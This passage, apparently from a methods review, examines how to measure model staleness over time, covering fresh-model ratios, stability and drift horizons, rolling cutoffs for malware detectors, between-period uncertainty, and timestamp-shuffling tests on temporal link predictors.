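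In Yearbook, one model's accuracy around 1970 was 99% on portraits from its own training period and 77% on later ones. Its average accuracy on those later years was about 90% of what fresh models achieved, so fresh models scored roughly 86%. By this estimate, about 13 points of the 22-point drop come from harder portraits and 9 from staleness. Staleness thus accounts for some 40% of the drop, though Iovine and colleagues attribute the drop largely to difficulty.

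A ratio of 0.90 can also understate how much worse the old model did. It got 23% of the later portraits wrong, while the fresh models got about 14% wrong, so it made over 60% more errors. Even a coin toss would have a ratio of 0.58 on the same portraits. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both models' accuracies before dividing helps, and gives the old model a ratio of about 0.75.

The fresh model has to be a fair comparison. Splitting the target period at random can leak test information into the fresh model's training, which makes the old model look staler than it is. Training the fresh model on the first half of the period and testing both models on the second half avoids this. If the period has too few examples, the fresh model may be poor, which makes the old one look better than it should. For a link predictor, both models also need the same events in memory, or the ratio will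 mix the effect of old weights with the effect of an old history.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated language models month by month on web pages from May 2013 to July 2024 and measured how well the models predicted held-out text from each month. Some months' pages are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the result of a reference model trained from scratch on all months. Nobody could have trained that reference model in 2015, but it works as a baseline because every model is compared with the same one. Models updated only on each new month's pages became much worse at predicting pages from several years earlier, so a gap in time can hurt performance on older data as well as newer data.

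### Recognising a season

Comparing a model with a fresh one does not by itself distinguish staleness from a seasonal effect. Suppose a shop trains a model on purchases through June. In December, when people buy gifts, a model trained on that month's purchases does much better, and the old model's ratio falls to 0.80. If the ratio returns to 0.96 in January, the season probably caused the drop, because a stale model usually stays behind until someone retrains it.

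Comparing models that were each trained on a single month shows seasonal effects more directly. If a model trained on last December predicts this December better than one trained on this November, that suggests a seasonal pattern. Cumulative training rules out this comparison because the November model has also been trained on last December's data. With less than a year of data, one can't distinguish a seasonal effect from a lasting change.

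### Stability and drift horizons

Iovine and colleagues also measure how long a model lasts. The *stability horizon* is the largest number of years h after training at which the ratio is still at or above a threshold δ:

stability horizon = max{h ≥ 0 : ratio after h years ≥ δ}

The *drift horizon* is the number of years until the model's accuracy has moved far enough from its starting value. A running total starts at zero. Each year it grows by the absolute difference between the current and the starting accuracy, minus a small tolerance ε:

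Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

The drift horizon is the first year in which this total exceeds a second threshold, λ.

The paper tests both measures on FMoW-Time, a set of satellite images that a model has to classify by what each place is used for, for example as an airport or a hospital. It sets δ to 0.6 and λ to 0.15 and follows each model for up to six years. The table shows four of the six methods. Fine-tuning keeps training the same model on each new year's data, Synaptic Intelligence and A-GEM are designed to learn new data without forgetting the old, and MoCo learns image features without labels and passes them to a classifier for data streams.

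| Method | Accuracy, same year | Accuracy, later years | Stability horizon | Drift horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |

The stability horizon distinguishes MoCo from fine-tuning. They start with almost the same accuracy, but MoCo's falls below 60% of a fresh model's about two years sooner. The drift horizon barely distinguishes the methods, even though A-GEM lost more than half of its accuracy and fine-tuning lost only a sixth.

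The 6.4-year average drift horizon for fine-tuning does not estimate how long a model lasts, because eight of the ten values behind it are placeholders. The values are 2, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7 years, where 7 marks a model whose total never crossed the threshold within the six years of testing. Iovine and colleagues suggest that the similar averages across methods indicate a common limit of about six years. A more likely reason is that all the methods share the same six-year window and the same placeholder. Four of the ten stability horizons for fine-tuning are also exactly six years, the longest the test could record, so the true values may be higher.

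The definitions have other weaknesses:

- *The ratio has a ceiling of 1.* If the old model gets 0.75 and the fresh one 0.60, the ratio is 1.25, but Iovine and colleagues record it as 1. This hides the cases where the old model wins, which can reveal a poor fresh model or a returning season. It also lowers averages. Ratios of 1.25 and 0.75 average 1, but after clipping they average 0.875.
- *The stability horizon can skip over a dip.* With ratios of 0.95, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65 in four successive years and a threshold of 0.6, the horizon is four years, although the model was below the threshold for two of them. The first year below the threshold would be a safer measure.
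- *The drift horizon counts improvements as drift.* If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and stays there, with ε at 0.02, the total is 0.08 after one year and 0.16 after two. The model then has a drift horizon of two years because it got better.
- *The drift horizon does not use the fresh model.* It compares the old model only with its own starting accuracy, so harder data can trigger it even if the model is not stale.

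Iovine and colleagues describe the drift horizon as the point where the decline becomes statistically significant, but the rule doesn't test for significance. It uses a threshold of 0.15 whether a year has 100 test images or 100,000, although with 100 images chance could easily move the accuracy by several points.

### Lucky splits and rolling cutoffs

A single cutoff can favour one method by chance, which Chow and colleagues call *temporal luck*. The training year may be unusually informative, or the data may change very little in the following year. They measured this with a *rolling cutoff*, training each malware detector on one year, testing it on the next, and then moving both forward by a year. The table gives the area under time (AUT) for the F1 score on their 2014–2018 data. MalScan detects malware by analysing which functions in an app call which others.

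| Detector | Train 2014, test 2015 | Train 2015, test 2016 | Train 2016, test 2017 | Train 2017, test 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

A tester who had only the last split would choose MalScan, even though it is far behind on the other three. On the APIGraph data, the choice of split mattered less for the best detector, HCC, which came first or tied for first on every split, scoring from 0.89 to 0.93.

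Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all splits, and on that basis they rate Drebin slightly above DeepDrebin. Four splits are too few to show that Drebin is better. It leads by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08 on the first three and trails by 0.02 on the last, so its average lead is 0.02, with a standard error of about the same size. The splits are also not independent, since 2015 is the test year in one and the training year in the next.

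In a drift matrix, this procedure uses only the cells just after the diagonal, so it measures how well models perform one year ahead but not how their performance changes as they age. The tester can measure that change by repeating the procedure with longer gaps. Five years of data provide four tests one year ahead, three tests two years ahead, two tests three years ahead and only one test four years ahead, so there is always the least evidence about the oldest models. Rolling cutoffs also require more computation than a placebo cutoff, because the tester must train a new model for each one.

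### Many users but few periods

Even a narrow confidence interval can leave out the variation between periods. In *Learning the Past from the Future*, Amarnath (2026) hid two-hour windows of Wikipedia edits and Reddit replies and tested whether later events help identify who interacted with whom during each window. On the Reddit data, 24 hours of later events raised the MRR by 0.108 (95% interval 0.098 to 0.118).

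Amarnath calculated that interval by repeatedly resampling the 2,686 users in the test, but every resample used the same three hidden windows, the only ones in the test. As Amarnath points out, the interval describes variation between users within those windows, not between independent periods. The smallest and largest gains in the three windows, 0.090 and 0.132, both lie outside the interval.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much wider the interval should be. Each window supplied a third of the test cases, so the middle gain must have been about 0.102. Treating the three windows as the sample gives an interval from about 0.05 to 0.16, five times as wide as the published one. The gain is still positive, but its size in another week is much less certain. Three values are very few for this calculation, and Amarnath calls for more test periods.

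The reason is that two kinds of variation contribute to the uncertainty. If b is the standard deviation between periods, w the standard deviation between users, k the number of periods and n the number of users in each, then:

variance of the average ≈ b²/k + w²/(k × n)

Adding users reduces only the w² term. With b at 0.05, w at 0.4, and three periods of 10,000 users each, the standard error is 0.029, almost all of it from differences between periods. Increasing the number of periods from three to twelve would halve the standard error, but having a hundred times as many users would barely change it.

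### Does the model use time at all?

A link predictor can go stale when the timing patterns it learned change, for example if students who used to reply within an hour now take a day. A model that ignores timing can't go stale in this way. Several studies therefore test whether a model uses timing by distorting the order or timing of events and checking whether its score falls.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Temporal Link Prediction through Counterfactual Analysis*, Rahman, Modell and Coon (2025) trained six models on real data and tested them on two distorted versions of the test events. One version shuffled the timestamps among the events, and the other added copies of each event at nearby times. The table gives average precision, in percent, for nodes seen in training.

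| Model and dataset | Original | Shuffled times | Added copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGN, UCI messages | 79.8 | 65.2 | 97.1 |
| TGN, Wikipedia edits | 94.7 | 84.9 | 99.1 |
| TGN, LastFM | 77.6 | 77.6 | 99.2 |
| DyGFormer, UCI messages | 96.0 | 95.2 | 99.4 |
| DyGFormer, LastFM | 91.0 | 91.0 | 99.1 |

Shuffling lowered the scores on the smallest dataset but hardly changed them on the largest. Rahman and colleagues list three possible reasons why a distortion does not lower a score: the model does not use time, the data contain no useful information about time, or the distortion is too weak.

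They also conclude that the models ignore how often edges occur, since the added copies usually raised the scores. This doesn't follow, because a copy of a recent event is easy to predict for any model that remembers recent pairs, so the distorted test was easier. The LastFM results are also suspicious because each of the six models got the same average precision before and after shuffling, to within 0.01 percentage points. Recent history clearly matters on LastFM, since the smoothed-count model did much worse there without the most recent events. Shuffling the times may barely have changed the models' input.

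Karpov, Kuleshov and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Interpreting Timestamp Permutations in Dynamic Link Prediction*. They shuffled the timestamps of events from before the test in training, in the history that the model uses during the test, or in both, and left the times of the real test events unchanged. The table shows how often TCL scored the real event above the negative one on the MOOC data.

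| | Original history in the test | Shuffled history in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original times | 81.90% | 81.87% |
| Trained on shuffled times | 73.87% | 73.92% |

Shuffling the history of a trained TCL model lowered its score by only 0.03 points, but this is weak evidence that TCL ignores time. The model uses only the 20 most recent interactions of each node, and newer events had often displaced the shuffled ones, so its inputs were unchanged for 68.37% of the test questions. When the inputs did change, the order of the two candidates changed in only 2.77% of cases, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

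The distortion also weakened during the test, changing the inputs for 39% of questions in the first tenth but only 14% in the last. Someone who plotted its effect by period could conclude that the model relied less and less on timing, when in fact fewer shuffled events were reaching it.

Other results show that TCL uses time. When Karpov and colleagues trained and tested it without the component that represents time gaps, its accuracy on the original data fell from 81.90% to 70.00%. The benefit of training on the original times also shrank, from 8.03 points to 3.64. DyGFormer uses much longer histories, so shuffling changed its inputs for 87.53% of the questions. Its accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points, while training on shuffled times lowered it by about 22 points.

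If a model scores lower after training on shuffled histories, the cause may be the lost order or the mismatch between those histories and the mostly real ones used in testing. *MambaTG* (2026), which introduces another link predictor, therefore adds a test with shuffled histories in both training and testing. If the score is still lower than with the original order throughout, the order itself contains useful information.

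One can also check for useful timing without a neural network. On the MOOC data, Karpov and colleagues trained logistic regressions on original and shuffled times and tested them against random negatives. When the inputs included the time since a node or pair last occurred, training on the original rather than shuffled times raised accuracy by 17.2 points. With only counts as inputs, the gain was about 3 points. Timing is therefore informative in these data, whether or not a particular neural model uses it.

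*Generating Causal Temporal Interaction Graphs for Counterfactual Validation of Temporal Link Prediction* (Rahman and Coon, 2026) generates artificial networks in which past events are known to affect later ones. Each possible link gets random opportunities to occur. At each opportunity, the generator adds up the influences of recent events, which can encourage or suppress the link, and the link occurs only if the sum is not negative. Shuffling the timestamps of these networks made TGN's predictions worse but not JODIE's. Missing information in the data can't explain JODIE's result, because the generator put the information there. Either JODIE did not use it, or the shuffling did not sufficiently change JODIE's inputs. A check like that of Karpov and colleagues could determine which.
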